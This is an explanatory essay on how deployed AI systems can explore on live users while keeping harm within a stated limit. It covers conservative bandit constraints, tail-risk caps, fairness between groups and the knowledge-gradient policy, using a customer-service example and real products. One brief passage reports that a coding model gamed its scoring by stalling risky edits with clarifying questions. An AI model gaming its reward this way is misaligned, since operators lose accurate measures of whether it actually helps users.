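# Keeping exploration by a deployed AI system within a stated limit on harm to its users

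## Why a deployed AI system experiments on its users

An AI system that keeps learning after its release learns from the people who use it. Each user gets an answer, a recommendation or an action, the operator records how it turned out, and the record shapes what later users get. Sometimes the system *explores*, which means it chooses an action partly for what the result will teach, even though another action looks better for the current user. That user bears the risk, while most of the benefit goes to later users. Researchers in statistics, operations research and machine learning have worked for decades on how to explore well, and more recently on how to keep the harm under a limit set in advance. Both lines of work start from the multi-armed bandit problem, which is named after a slot machine.

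### The bandit problem

A gambler choosing among several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", does not know each machine's average payout. Each pull shows only what that machine pays, not what the others would have paid. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem this way, with a learner who picks one "arm" in each round and receives and observes only that arm's reward.

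For a deployed AI system, the arms are *options*, the actions it can choose for a user. A round is a *trial*, one use of the system on one user, from which the system can learn. One option is usually the *baseline*, the established way of acting, whose results people know and accept and to which the system can always return.

A system that always takes the option with the highest estimate can go on underrating another option for as long as it runs, because it never uses that option and so never sees a result that could raise the estimate. It does correct overestimates, because it uses the overrated option and lowers the estimate when the results are worse than expected.

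Simulations show that exploring can improve results. Warren Powell's online guide *Optimal Learning* describes a rule called interval estimation, which scores each option by its current estimate plus a multiple of the estimate's standard deviation, a measure of uncertainty, and picks the option with the highest score. With a multiple of zero, the rule always picks the option that currently looks best, and it did poorly in Powell's test problem. It did best with a multiple of around 1.7. That figure is specific to the test problem, and finding it took 10,000 simulations for each value tried, but the finding that ignoring uncertainty does poorly applies more generally.

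In principle one can calculate the ideal balance between using what one knows and finding out more. The calculation has to cover every state of belief the system might reach, and the researchers who first wrote it down in the 1950s could not solve it. In 1974 John Gittins found a way to split it into one smaller problem per option. According to Powell, even that was too cumbersome for practitioners to adopt, and most of the field has used simpler rules since.

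### A customer-service AI with two procedures

A company runs a customer-service AI. The company knows from long use that its baseline procedure averages 10 points per customer on its outcome scale. Someone proposes a new procedure. The company's best guess of the new procedure's true average is 9, and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. Individual customers' outcomes vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 8. The system will serve another 100,000 customers.

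The distribution with mean 9 and standard deviation 2 is the *prior*, the probabilities the system assigns before it has any data. Under this prior, the new procedure has about a 31% chance of being better than the baseline. A system that always chooses the option that looks best compares 9 with 10 and gives the first customer the baseline. It learns nothing about the new procedure from this, so it makes the same choice for the other 99,999 customers. Interval estimation would give the first customer the new procedure with any multiple of the standard deviation above 0.5, since 9 plus half of 2 is 10.

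After some trials the system replaces the prior with a *posterior*, which is the prior updated with the data. Single outcomes have a variance of 64 and the prior has a variance of 4, so the prior carries as much weight as 16 customers' results. If the first customer on the new procedure scores 17, the estimate rises only from 9 to (16 × 9 + 17) / 17, or about 9.5. If 48 customers average 11, the posterior has a mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the chance that the new procedure is the better one rises from 31% to 69%.

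*Loss* is how much worse users fare than they would under the baseline. *Regret* is the total shortfall against always choosing the best option. Suppose the baseline averages 10 points and the new procedure's true average is 7. The baseline is then the best option, so 1,000 trials of the new procedure produce 3,000 points of both loss and regret. If the new procedure's true average is instead 12, a system that never leaves the baseline causes no loss, but its regret over 100,000 customers is 200,000 points. Wu and colleagues count a learner as failing unless its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so this system fails by their standard even though it does users no harm.

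Loss in this sense is a comparison of averages. Even if the new procedure's true average were 12, about 40% of the customers who got it would score below 10, because individual outcomes vary so widely. A bad result for one customer is therefore weak evidence that the procedure harmed that customer, and nobody sees how they would have done under the baseline.

A system with these beliefs expects to lose a point on each early trial of the new procedure, but it still has reason to explore because it can use what it learns to choose the better procedure for the rest of its 100,000 customers. If the company knew the new procedure's true average today, it could pick the better procedure for everyone. Under the prior, the expected gain from doing so is about 0.4 points per customer, or 39,600 points in all, which is the most that any amount of learning can be expected to add. A simple test comes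 close to that by giving the new procedure to the first 1,000 customers, then giving everyone else whichever procedure has the higher estimate. Its expected gain is about 37,600 points, after subtracting the 1,000 points that the system expects to lose during the test.

On those figures, refusing to experiment looks hard to defend, but the customers who bear the loss are not the ones who gain. The first 1,000 customers lose an expected point each so that the other 99,000 can do better. There is also about a 2% chance that the true average is below 5, in which case the first 1,000 lose more than 5,000 points in total. Nothing in the calculation so far would stop the company from making that trade. A company that follows a rule such as the knowledge gradient, which quantifies what it would learn from one more trial, makes the same trade customer by customer.

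The example assumes that averages stay constant and that each result arrives before the next decision. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AExGym*, a set of test environments built from real experiments, list the complications that arise in practice: results come late and in large batches, outcomes drift with factors such as the day of the week, and experimenters care about several outcomes at once. On data from the retailer ASOS, with its natural drift, all the adaptive methods they tested were worse at finding the best option than splitting users equally.

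### Learning before release and learning in service

The obvious way to spare the first 1,000 customers is to have the system learn somewhere else. Powell's guide separates learning in a laboratory or simulator from learning in the field, where one has to accept poor outcomes. Only the final choice counts in a simulator, so the company can test the new procedure on a million simulated complaints, and handle most of them badly, without harming any customer. In service, every user's result counts, including the results of users the system is learning from.

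*Simple regret* scores a method of experimenting by the gap between the best option and the option chosen at the end. As Wang and colleagues formalise it, everything that happens during the experiment gets a value of zero. That is right for a simulator but strange when the subjects are customers, because it ignores any harm done to them during the experiment. Yet engineers often run ordinary A/B tests, which assign users at random to an old or a new version and compare the results, on live customers with only the final decision in mind. Such tests, with the share of users on each version fixed at the start, are still the most common kind of experiment in practice. They are also exploration, although engineers rather than the system decide how much of it to do.

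Tests run before release only partly predict what real users will do, so some things can be learned only after release. *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines this problem at Spotify, where teams would like to replace slow A/B tests with quick tests on a fixed set of sample prompts. This can work if the relation between test score and effect on users is the same for future changes as for past ones, but that is hard to verify, and the relation can change. In the paper's worked example, the test explains 60% of the variation in live results (a naive analysis of the same noisy data would give 24%). If the customer-service company had a test that good and could run it without error, the standard deviation of its uncertainty about the new procedure would fall from 2 to about 1.3, a useful reduction that would still leave much to learn from customers.

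Companies that train models face the same gap between simulation and real use. The computer a coding assistant works on is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing it is much harder. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they trained one of their models on real use for this reason.

### Products that learn from live use

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI that was renamed Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion to accept or ignore. In 2025 the model handled more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain of the company that makes Cursor, explains how the model learns from these requests. The model chooses its actions partly at random, and training then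 makes it more likely to repeat those that users accepted and less likely to repeat those they rejected. In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing no suggestion scores 0, so showing a suggestion raises the expected score only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The method needs data from the current version of the model, so each time training changes the model, the company has to put the new version in front of users to collect more. One round of collection and training took an hour and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. An unwanted suggestion does only the small harm of distracting the user for a moment, which is partly why such short rounds are tolerable.

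By 2026 the company was doing something similar with Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks, and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues acknowledge that an update may be worse than the last version in unexpected ways, so the company tests each one before release. In A/B tests, the training increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

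Fin, the customer-service AI of the software company Intercom, is a closer match to the running example. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that Fin resolves almost two million issues a week in 2026. At that rate, it would serve 100,000 customers in under nine hours. Intercom tests new models on past conversations and then in live A/B trials, according to OpenAI's *Intercom's three lessons for creating a sustainable AI advantage* (2025). *How Honeycomb Helped Intercom Transform the Way They Observe and Operate Fin.ai* (Mykhailov, 2026) describes dozens of A/B tests running at any time, with each successful change adding only a fraction of a percentage point to the share of conversations resolved. Detecting gains that small takes many users. With the running example's scatter, the average of 64 trials is typically off by about a point, and reducing that error to a tenth of a point takes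 6,400 trials.

Most of these tests try something that Intercom hopes is better, but in late 2024 the company deliberately slowed Fin down to learn how delay affects results. *Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) describes the test. Ninety per cent of conversations went on as before, and the rest got an extra 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds, with the longest delay going to 1% of conversations. The team expected satisfaction to fall, which makes this a pure case of exploration, in which the operator gives users a treatment it expects to be worse in order to gain information. The team kept the delays within the range that users already experienced so that nobody would notice. Satisfaction scores showed no clear change, however, and resolutions that users confirmed with positive feedback rose by about 0.4 percentage points at the longer delays.

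The overall resolution rate also rose, by up to 2 points, but this may overstate how many more users were helped. Fin also counts a conversation as resolved when the user gets an answer and leaves without complaining or asking for a human, and Tabacof had expected more of these "resolutions" because impatient people would give up. In a related problem, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because its scoring did not penalise code it had not written. The company had to change the scoring. Loss is measured in the units of the chosen outcome, so a user can fare worse while the measure goes up.

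Companies can now also buy tools for live comparison. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes one that compares versions of an AI agent on real traffic. A trial can now have consequences outside the conversation, because some agents act for their users. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, send emails and make purchases for their users. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), however, OpenAI promises a security check on every purchase made through its payment service.

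Wu and colleagues describe the manager of a fictional company who wants to use a bandit algorithm on the company's website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of current revenue at any point. The algorithm must explore to do well in the long run, but exploring risks losses beyond that limit. Earlier work that they review shows that a learner that also observes the results of the options it did not choose can keep its shortfall against a default option constant while learning almost as well. A deployed system observes only the result of the option it chose for each user, so the question is whether it can still explore and guarantee a limit on the harm.

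## Stating the limit: whose loss, compared with what, and how certainly

Suppose the customer-service company adopts a rule that an experiment may leave a customer at most 0.5 points worse off than the baseline would. Two engineers could apply this rule to the same trial and reach opposite conclusions, because it leaves open which loss counts and how sure the company must be about it.

### Three readings of a 0.5-point cap

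Say the system tosses a coin to decide whether the next customer gets the new procedure or the baseline. The company's best guess is that the new procedure averages 9 points against the baseline's 10. Before the toss, the customer has an even chance of losing an expected point. The expected loss is 0.5, so the trial respects the cap. Write p for the probability of getting the new procedure, b for the baseline's average, m for the new procedure's average and c for the cap. The condition is then:

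p × (b − m) ≤ c

After the toss, a customer who got the new procedure has an expected loss of 1 point, which is over the cap. On this reading the condition applies to the option that the system actually chose:

b − m ≤ c

Both calculations treat the best guess as if it were the true average. A more careful company might want the cap to hold with 97.5% probability, given what it believes about the new procedure:

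P(b − m ≤ c) ≥ 0.975

Under the prior, which has a mean of 9 points and a standard deviation of 2, the true average has a 97.5% chance of being above 5.1 (9 − 1.96 × 2). The loss to compare with the cap is therefore about 4.9 points, almost ten times the 0.5 points allowed. The chance that the loss is within the cap is only 40%. The company could still explore if it went back to judging the trial before the draw that assigns customers to a procedure, but it would have to give the new procedure to about one customer in ten instead of one in two.

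Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study both a cap on the expected loss before an option is drawn at random and a cap on the option drawn. They point out that in an ordinary bandit problem, no system can explore and also guarantee that every option it chooses is within the cap, because the only way to find out whether an option is within the cap is to use it, which may break the cap. A cap on the expected loss before the draw avoids this problem, because the system can choose the unknown option with low probability and the baseline with high probability, as long as there is a known limit on how bad the unknown option could be.

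That is an advantage, but tossing a coin doesn't help the customers who get the new procedure. If the system tosses one for each of 100,000 customers, about 50,000 of them lose an expected point each and the others lose nothing, and the company can truthfully report an expected loss of 0.5 points per customer. The best defence of judging the trial before the coin tosses is that every customer faced the same odds. Patients in a randomised medical trial also face the same odds, but they have agreed to it.

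The 97.5% in the example is a probability under the company's prior, so a company with an overconfident prior will break its cap more often than it expects. Much of the bandit literature instead uses a guarantee that does not depend on a prior. Whatever the true averages are, the chance that the system ever breaks the cap must be at most δ, a small number the operator picks in advance.

### What to measure and what to compare it with

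So far the cap applies to the same outcome that the company is trying to improve. That can be a mistake, since Fin's count of resolved conversations can rise when customers give up. Pacchiano and colleagues let the cap apply to a separate measure. In one of their examples, a company wants its app's notifications to increase engagement but also wants to limit how many people get tired of them and turn them off. Their analysis allows several caps at once, each with its own measure and threshold. Their regret bound then depends on the cap that the baseline meets by the smallest margin, so adding a cap that it meets easily does not make the bound worse.

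The choice of baseline can matter as much as the size of the cap. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm as an outcome worse than some default, and accepts that people may disagree about the default. On this account, two people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may be disagreeing about what to compare the death with. A company's choice is easier, but it can still get it wrong. If it compares each release with the one before, ten releases in a row can each lose 0.5 points and stay within the cap, leaving customers 5 points worse off. A company that releases a new version every five hours, as the makers of Composer sometimes did, could reach that loss in about two days. Comparing every release with one fixed version prevents this accumulation.

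Researchers usually state the cap as a percentage of the baseline's result. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), for example, the expected result on every trial has to satisfy

m ≥ (1 − α) × b

where b is what the baseline would average on that trial and α is the fraction that the system may lose. With b at 10 points, an α of 5% gives the cap of 0.5 points. A percentage adjusts itself when some kinds of trial are worth more than others, which suits revenue. It suits a satisfaction score less well, because the zero on such a scale is often arbitrary. If the company added 90 points to everyone's score, nothing would change for customers, but 5% of the baseline would now be 5 points.

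The running example assumes that the company knows its baseline's average exactly. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) shows how an obvious cautious test can go wrong when it does not. Suppose the company knows only that the baseline averages between 9 and 11. The test checks whether the lowest plausible value for an option is at least 95% of the highest plausible value for the baseline. The baseline itself fails, since 9 is less than 10.45 (95% of 11), even though it cannot lose anything relative to itself. This happens because the test counts the same uncertainty twice. Cheng instead puts the bound on the difference between the option and 95% of the baseline. For the baseline, that difference is 5% of its own average, which is at least 0.45, so the baseline passes. In one set of simulations, this change cut the share of rounds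 on which the system had to fall back on the baseline from 88% to 19%, with the same cap and confidence level.

### Per trial or in total

A company may care less about each trial than about the total. Wu and colleagues' *Conservative Bandits* uses a cumulative cap, which adds up the averages of the options chosen so far:

m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ ≥ (1 − α) × b × t, for every t

In the running example, with α at 5%, the total loss after t customers may be at most 0.5 × t. Each customer served with the baseline adds 0.5 points of allowed loss for later exploration. If the new procedure's true average is 9, trying it on one customer uses up 0.5 points, so one baseline customer has to come first. If the company wants to be 97.5% sure and plans for an average of 5.1, a trial uses up 4.4 points, so nine baseline customers have to come first.

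The words "for every t" also make a large difference. Suppose the company wants to run its test on 1,000 customers in a row and plans for the same bad case. If the cap holds at every moment, the company must first serve about 8,800 customers with the baseline. If the cap applies only at the end, the company can start at once, since the total allowance for 100,000 customers is 50,000 points. It could even lose 4.9 points on each of the first 10,000 customers by using the new procedure, and still meet the limit by using the baseline for everyone else.

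The fictional company in Wu and colleagues' paper needs cash every day, so a promise that covers only the end of its five-year plan would not help it. Wu and colleagues also show that the weaker promise gains little in theory, because even a system that has to respect the cap only at the end cannot have a better worst-case guarantee on regret.

A cap that holds at every moment does stop the system from exploring on its very first trial, when it has saved nothing. Cheng therefore adds a fixed reserve, R, to the budget:

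R + (m₁ + … + mₜ) − (1 − α) × (b₁ + … + bₜ) ≥ 0, for every t

Here b₁ to bₜ are the baseline's averages on each trial, which may vary from trial to trial. With a reserve of 4.5 points, the company could try the new procedure on its first customer and still be 97.5% sure of respecting the cap. As Cheng stresses, a reserve allows the company to lose more but does not make it any surer about the new procedure.

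The objection to every cumulative cap is that the customers who build up the budget are not the ones who bear the loss. Nine people who got good service do not make things right for the tenth. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, set a limit for each episode, meaning one complete run of a task, such as a robot's walk from start to finish:

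P(Vₖ ≥ γ for every episode k) ≥ 1 − δ

Vₖ is the expected total reward in episode k, and γ is a threshold below what the baseline achieves. Exceeding γ in one episode does not allow the system to fall below it in another. Li and colleagues argue that this suits a robot that must not damage itself while learning to walk. But the condition does not guarantee that the robot avoids damage, because Vₖ is an average over the system's random choices and over chance events in the world. The robot can respect the limit in every episode and still fall over in some of them.

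### Limits on what actually happens

If the robot's owner wants to limit the falls themselves, the cap has to apply to the result of the trial rather than its expectation. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, call this a *realised-cost constraint*. If C is the cost that actually occurs on a trial and τ is the cap, the condition is:

P(C ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

They want it because some actions make results less predictable as well as worse on average. A higher dose of a drug may have more varied effects than a lower one, and a fast robot arm is harder to position exactly than a slow one. So two actions can have the same expected harm but very different chances of a disaster.

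In their model the system chooses a dose between 0 and 1, and the dose scales both the expected cost and the random variation around it. To respect the constraint, the system adds a safety margin to the expected cost and lowers the dose until the total fits under the cap:

dose effect × (expected cost at full dose + σ × √(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

Here σ measures the random variation at full dose. The system does not know the expected cost at first, so it uses the highest value consistent with its data. In the experiments, costs exceeded the cap on 0.02% of trials, compared with 13% to 24%, depending on the cap, for a method that capped only the expected cost. That method still met its guarantee, which was only that the average would stay under the cap. Someone who reads "cost must stay below τ" in a policy document might well expect more than a limit on the average.

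The same idea is harder to apply to the customer-service company. Individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 8 points, so about 48% of customers on the baseline score more than 0.5 points below the baseline average. A realised cap of 0.5 points would rule out the baseline as well as the new procedure. The company also has no equivalent of a zero dose, because it has to answer the customer somehow.

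It could choose a looser cap, such as requiring that at least 97.5% of customers score no more than 20 points below the baseline's average. The baseline passes this easily. So does a new procedure with a true average of 7, because under 2% of its customers score that low. Yet that procedure lowers customers' scores by 3 points on average, six times the drop the original rule allowed. A cap on realised loss protects against very bad individual results, but where outcomes vary this much it cannot replace a cap on the expected loss.

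Dragazis and Pacchiano use separate error probabilities for bad luck on a trial and for mistakes in the system's estimates, because the two harm people in different patterns. If the company tolerates a 2.5% chance of a bad result on each trial, it should expect up to 2,500 bad results scattered among 100,000 customers. If it tolerates a 2.5% chance of being wrong about the new procedure's average, most likely nothing goes wrong, but a mistake would affect everyone on the new procedure at once. A policy that only says "with 97.5% confidence" doesn't specify which kind of error it limits.

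A cumulative cap can also apply to realised losses. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) requires the rewards the system has actually received to stay above a fixed share of the baseline's at every moment, with certainty. This is meant for users such as a start-up with debts, which has to pay its creditors out of the money it actually earned. Certainty is possible in that setting because no reward can be below zero and the baseline's reward is a known constant, or at least lies within known limits. A customer-service baseline is much less predictable. With the running example's scatter, it would take about 1,000 customers before even the baseline had a 97.5% chance of a realised total within 0.5 points per customer of its own expected total. After 100,000 customers the scatter has mostly averaged out, so a cap on the realised total is almost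 the same as a cap on the expected total.

### What an average hides

An expected loss of 1 point may mean that everyone on the new procedure fares slightly worse, or that 19 customers in 20 fare exactly as before and the twentieth loses 20 points. The average loss is the same in both cases, so a cap on the average applies to them equally.

One way to tell them apart is to cap the average of the worst losses. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average loss among a stated share of the worst cases. When one customer in twenty loses 20 points, the CVaR for the worst 5% is 20 and for the worst 10% it is 10. When everyone loses 1 point, both figures are 1. The company can therefore add a second condition to its cap on the average:

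average loss among the worst 5% of customers ≤ c_tail

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies such a cap to toxic output from language models, where a few terrible responses matter more than the average. The method keeps the CVaR of the actual losses close to its target even if conditions change or someone deliberately tries to disrupt it. The guarantee tightens slowly because the worst cases are by definition rare. With a hundred times as many trials, the possible excess over the target shrinks by a factor of 10, compared with a factor of 100 for similar methods that control an ordinary average.

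Chen and colleagues can measure the toxicity of each response directly. Loss compared with a baseline is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same customer's outcome under both procedures. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, shows how much this matters. Suppose the new procedure has the same average score and spread as the baseline. If every customer would score the same under either procedure, nobody loses anything. If a customer's two scores are unrelated, half of all customers do worse under the new procedure, and Kallus's formula gives an average loss of about 20 points for the worst-affected tenth. An A/B test would produce the same data in both cases. Comparing the worst tenth of scores under each procedure does not help, because those scores may come from different kinds of people.

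One could instead limit the share of people who fare worse, which *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) calls the "fraction negatively affected". This share cannot be observed directly either, and it ignores how much each person loses. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show that comparing options by this share can also produce a circular ranking. In their hypothetical example, one in six patients with untreated latent tuberculosis dies within a year and the others stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with a highly drug-resistant form. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form.

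At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A company that replaced its baseline whenever at least half of its customers would gain could likewise end up with a procedure that leaves most of them worse off than the original did. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which cannot produce a circular ranking like this. That seems right for choosing between procedures, but an expected utility is an average, so it hides how gains and losses are distributed among customers.

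Groups are a partial way out, because a company can measure a group's average even though it cannot measure an individual's loss. Kallus proves that the worst-affected tenth of people fare at least as badly as the worst tenth picked out by their known characteristics. Bad results for an identifiable group are thus proof of harm, while good results for every group are not proof of safety. In a case study of a hypothetical change to French job-search counselling, he found a small average benefit together with harm to a substantial part of the population. A cap for each group is easy to write down:

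average loss in group g ≤ c, for every group g

If the one customer in twenty who loses 20 points always belongs to the same group, such as people who write in a particular language, that loss violates this condition but stays within a 1-point cap on the overall average. Some published caps allow such losses by design. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), several parties share each decision and the cap applies to their average result, so one party can lose heavily on every round if the others' results keep the average within the cap.

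Systems that explore efficiently may even produce such an arrangement. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) describe two groups of users who share one uncertain option, which is worse than the known alternative each group has. Suppose each trial of the option loses 1 point for group A or 4 points for group B. Trying it only on group A reveals that it is bad with the least total loss, but group A then takes all of that loss while group B benefits from the knowledge. Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, every policy with the lowest possible long-run regret is unfair in this way, leaving some group no better off than if it had learned alone.

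Baek and Farias propose a policy that divides the benefit of learning together among groups. They tested it on data about warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies up to tenfold between patients. The policy spread the gains more evenly across patients of different races and ages, and total regret rose only slightly. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) instead studies how to limit the regret of whichever group has the most.

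## How much loss a knowledge-gradient policy accepts when nothing restrains it

A cap matters only if the system would otherwise exceed it, which depends on how the system decides when to explore. Under a *knowledge-gradient policy*, the system estimates how much the result of a trial would improve later decisions and compares that gain with the current user's expected loss. If the company sets no cap, only this comparison limits the user's loss.

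### The value of one more trial

The *value of information* of some observations is the expected result of the best decision one can make after seeing them, minus the expected result of the best decision one can make now. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, trace the idea through several fields, including George Stigler's work on buyers searching for the best price and the management of health risks. An observation has value only if it might change a decision. For example, the next customer's score has no value if the company would keep the baseline whatever that score was.

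The *knowledge gradient* is the value of the information from one more trial, computed as if the system could learn nothing after it. Researchers first used it for problems in which only the final choice counts. *The Knowledge Gradient Algorithm for a General Class of Online Learning Problems* (Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier, 2012) adapted it to systems that learn while in use, where every trial's result counts. The calculation is short enough for a spreadsheet, and *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (Reyes and Powell, 2020) explains it for scientists with little training in statistics.

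It starts with the belief update. Let θ be the current estimate of an option's average, s² the variance of that estimate and σ² the variance of single outcomes. After an outcome y, the new estimate is a weighted average:

new θ = (θ/s² + y/σ²) / (1/s² + 1/σ²)

Before the trial nobody knows y, so the new estimate is itself uncertain. On average it equals the old one, because a system that expected to revise its estimate upwards should already have done so. Its variance equals the amount by which the trial reduces the system's uncertainty:

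σ̃² = s² − 1 / (1/s² + 1/σ²)

The next step is the expected change in the best estimate. Suppose the option's estimate is d points away from that of its best rival. The trial changes the decision only if it moves the estimate past the rival's. With normally distributed beliefs and outcomes, the average gain from such changes is

KG = σ̃ × [φ(z) − z × Φ(−z)], where z = d/σ̃

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −z. For an option that currently looks worse than its rival, KG is the average amount by which its estimate ends up above the rival's, counting cases where it stays below as zero.

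KG is a gain per later trial. If this really were the last chance to learn, the system would use whichever option then looked best on all N later trials, so the gain counts N times. The rule is therefore to choose the option with the largest

θ + N × KG

### 287 customers

For the new procedure in the running example, θ is 9, s² is 4 and σ² is 64. One trial reduces the variance from 4 to 64/17, or about 3.76, so σ̃² is about 0.235 and σ̃ is about 0.485. The estimate has to rise by one point to overtake the baseline, which is 2.06 times σ̃ and has about a 2% chance. The formula gives a knowledge gradient of about 0.0035 points per later customer.

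The baseline's knowledge gradient is zero because the company already knows the baseline's average. The baseline scores 10, and the new procedure scores 9 + 0.0035 × N, where N is the number of customers remaining. The policy chooses the new procedure if more than about 287 customers remain, which is how many an AI system as busy as Intercom's Fin serves in about a minute and a half. With fewer, the policy gives everyone the baseline. With 100,000, it gives the first customer the new procedure, accepting an expected loss of 1 point for that customer in exchange for an expected gain of about 349 points for the others combined.

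In general, the policy tries a worse-looking option when

expected loss on this trial < N × KG

The right-hand side depends on the number of later users and on what the system believes, but not on how much loss the current user can bear. With the same beliefs and twice as many later users, the policy would accept twice the loss, so the inequality does not set a fixed cap.

The largest expected loss that the policy would accept for the first customer is far below 349 points, because an option that looks worse is less likely to overtake the baseline and so has a lower knowledge gradient. If the standard deviation stays at 2 and only the new procedure's estimate is lowered, the policy accepts an expected loss on the first trial of at most 1.2 points with 1,000 later customers, 1.5 with 10,000, 1.8 with 100,000 and 2.0 with a million. This maximum grows slowly with the number of later customers,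 but it has no upper limit.

The company's uncertainty matters much more than the number of customers:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Later customers needed to justify an expected loss of 1 point | Largest expected loss accepted with 100,000 later customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 180 quadrillion | 0.4 points |
| 1.5 | about 99,000 | 1.0 points |
| 2 | 287 | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 4 | 6.5 points |

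A company that knows very little about a procedure will thus accept a large expected loss to learn about it, because the formula counts only the chance that the option turns out better than its rival. With a prior mean of 9, raising the standard deviation from 2 to 4 also raises the chance that the true average is below 5 from about 2% to 16%. This added risk doesn't lower the knowledge gradient, because the policy can always go back to the baseline after a bad result. A terrible option is therefore no worse than a mediocre one for later users, but it is considerably worse for the customer who tries it.

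### Learning about a whole range of options from one trial

So far a trial of the new procedure teaches the company only about that procedure. Often options resemble each other. A doctor who sees how a patient responds to 20 milligrams of a drug learns something about 25 milligrams, and a shop that tries one price learns something about neighbouring prices. One can express this by giving the system *correlated beliefs*, in which the covariance between two options shows how far a surprise about one should change the estimate of the other. After a trial of option x, the estimate for any option y changes by

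Cov(x, y) / (Var(x) + σ²) × (outcome − estimate for x)

Suppose the new procedure comes in two versions, both with the prior used so far, and the company's beliefs about them have a correlation of 0.8. A score of 17 on the first version still raises its estimate to about 9.47, but it also raises the estimate for the untried version to about 9.38. If the options are a range of doses, one trial shifts the entire curve of estimates, most strongly near the dose tried. The knowledge gradient is then the expected rise in the curve's highest point.

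A system can also assume a formula for the curve and learn its few unknown numbers. Reyes and Powell describe a search for cancer drugs among 100,000 possible molecules, with a budget for testing 40 or 50. A model with a few dozen unknown numbers predicts how well each molecule works, so each test improves the estimates for molecules nobody has made. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient* applies the same idea to web advertising, where a model fitted to the results of some ads can estimate the value of thousands.

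Correlated beliefs can reduce harm, because fewer users have to try bad options, but they also give the system a reason to choose an option it knows is not the best. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2017) gives an artificial example. One of many options gives a reward of 1, the others give nothing, and nobody knows which is which. A further option never gives more than 1/2, but the exact amount reveals which option gives 1. One popular rule chooses the option with the highest plausible value. Another, *Thompson sampling*, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. A system following either rule would never choose the revealing option and would try the others one at a time. The knowledge gradient takes into account what the system would learn about other options, so it may give one user an option that cannot be the best for anyone.

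The benefit of including correlations in the knowledge gradient is less clear. Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, simulated problems with ten options whose averages were correlated, using 40,000 runs. All the policies used the correlations when updating their estimates. The full knowledge-gradient policy also used them when choosing the next option, and it did clearly worse than a version that chose as if the options were unrelated. Edwards and colleagues could not explain why, and they note that the full version had done better in earlier work on problems where only the final choice counts. In the 2016 tests, the benefit of correlations came from the updating, which any policy can do.

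The original tests by Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier also used normally distributed outcomes, with 50 trials in each problem. Their policy did well against several others, including one based on an approximation to Gittins's solution of the bandit problem, although the results with correlated beliefs were mixed. Edwards and colleagues think the Gittins approximation was a weak benchmark. It was designed for endless problems in which later rewards count for less, so Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier had to tune the discount rate to use it. When Edwards and colleagues adjusted an older approximation for the number of trials left, it came close to the knowledge gradient's performance on problems with ten options, up to 400 trials and moderate noise. With much less noise, the older approximation did very badly and the knowledge gradient was clearly better.

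### At least as good as ceasing to learn

The best argument for the policy is that, as Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier prove, its expected total reward is at least that of a system that stops learning now and, on every remaining trial, uses the option that currently looks best.

The proof starts with a system that stops learning now, which gets the highest current estimate on this trial and on each of the N later ones. If it instead uses the same option on this trial, learns from the result and then stops learning, its expected total is at least as high, because it can keep using that option and will switch only if the result favours another. The knowledge-gradient policy chooses the option with the highest expected total from learning on one more trial and then stopping, so its choice is at least as good as this one. The same argument applies on the next trial, where continuing with the policy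 is at least as good as stopping. Working backwards from the last trial proves the theorem.

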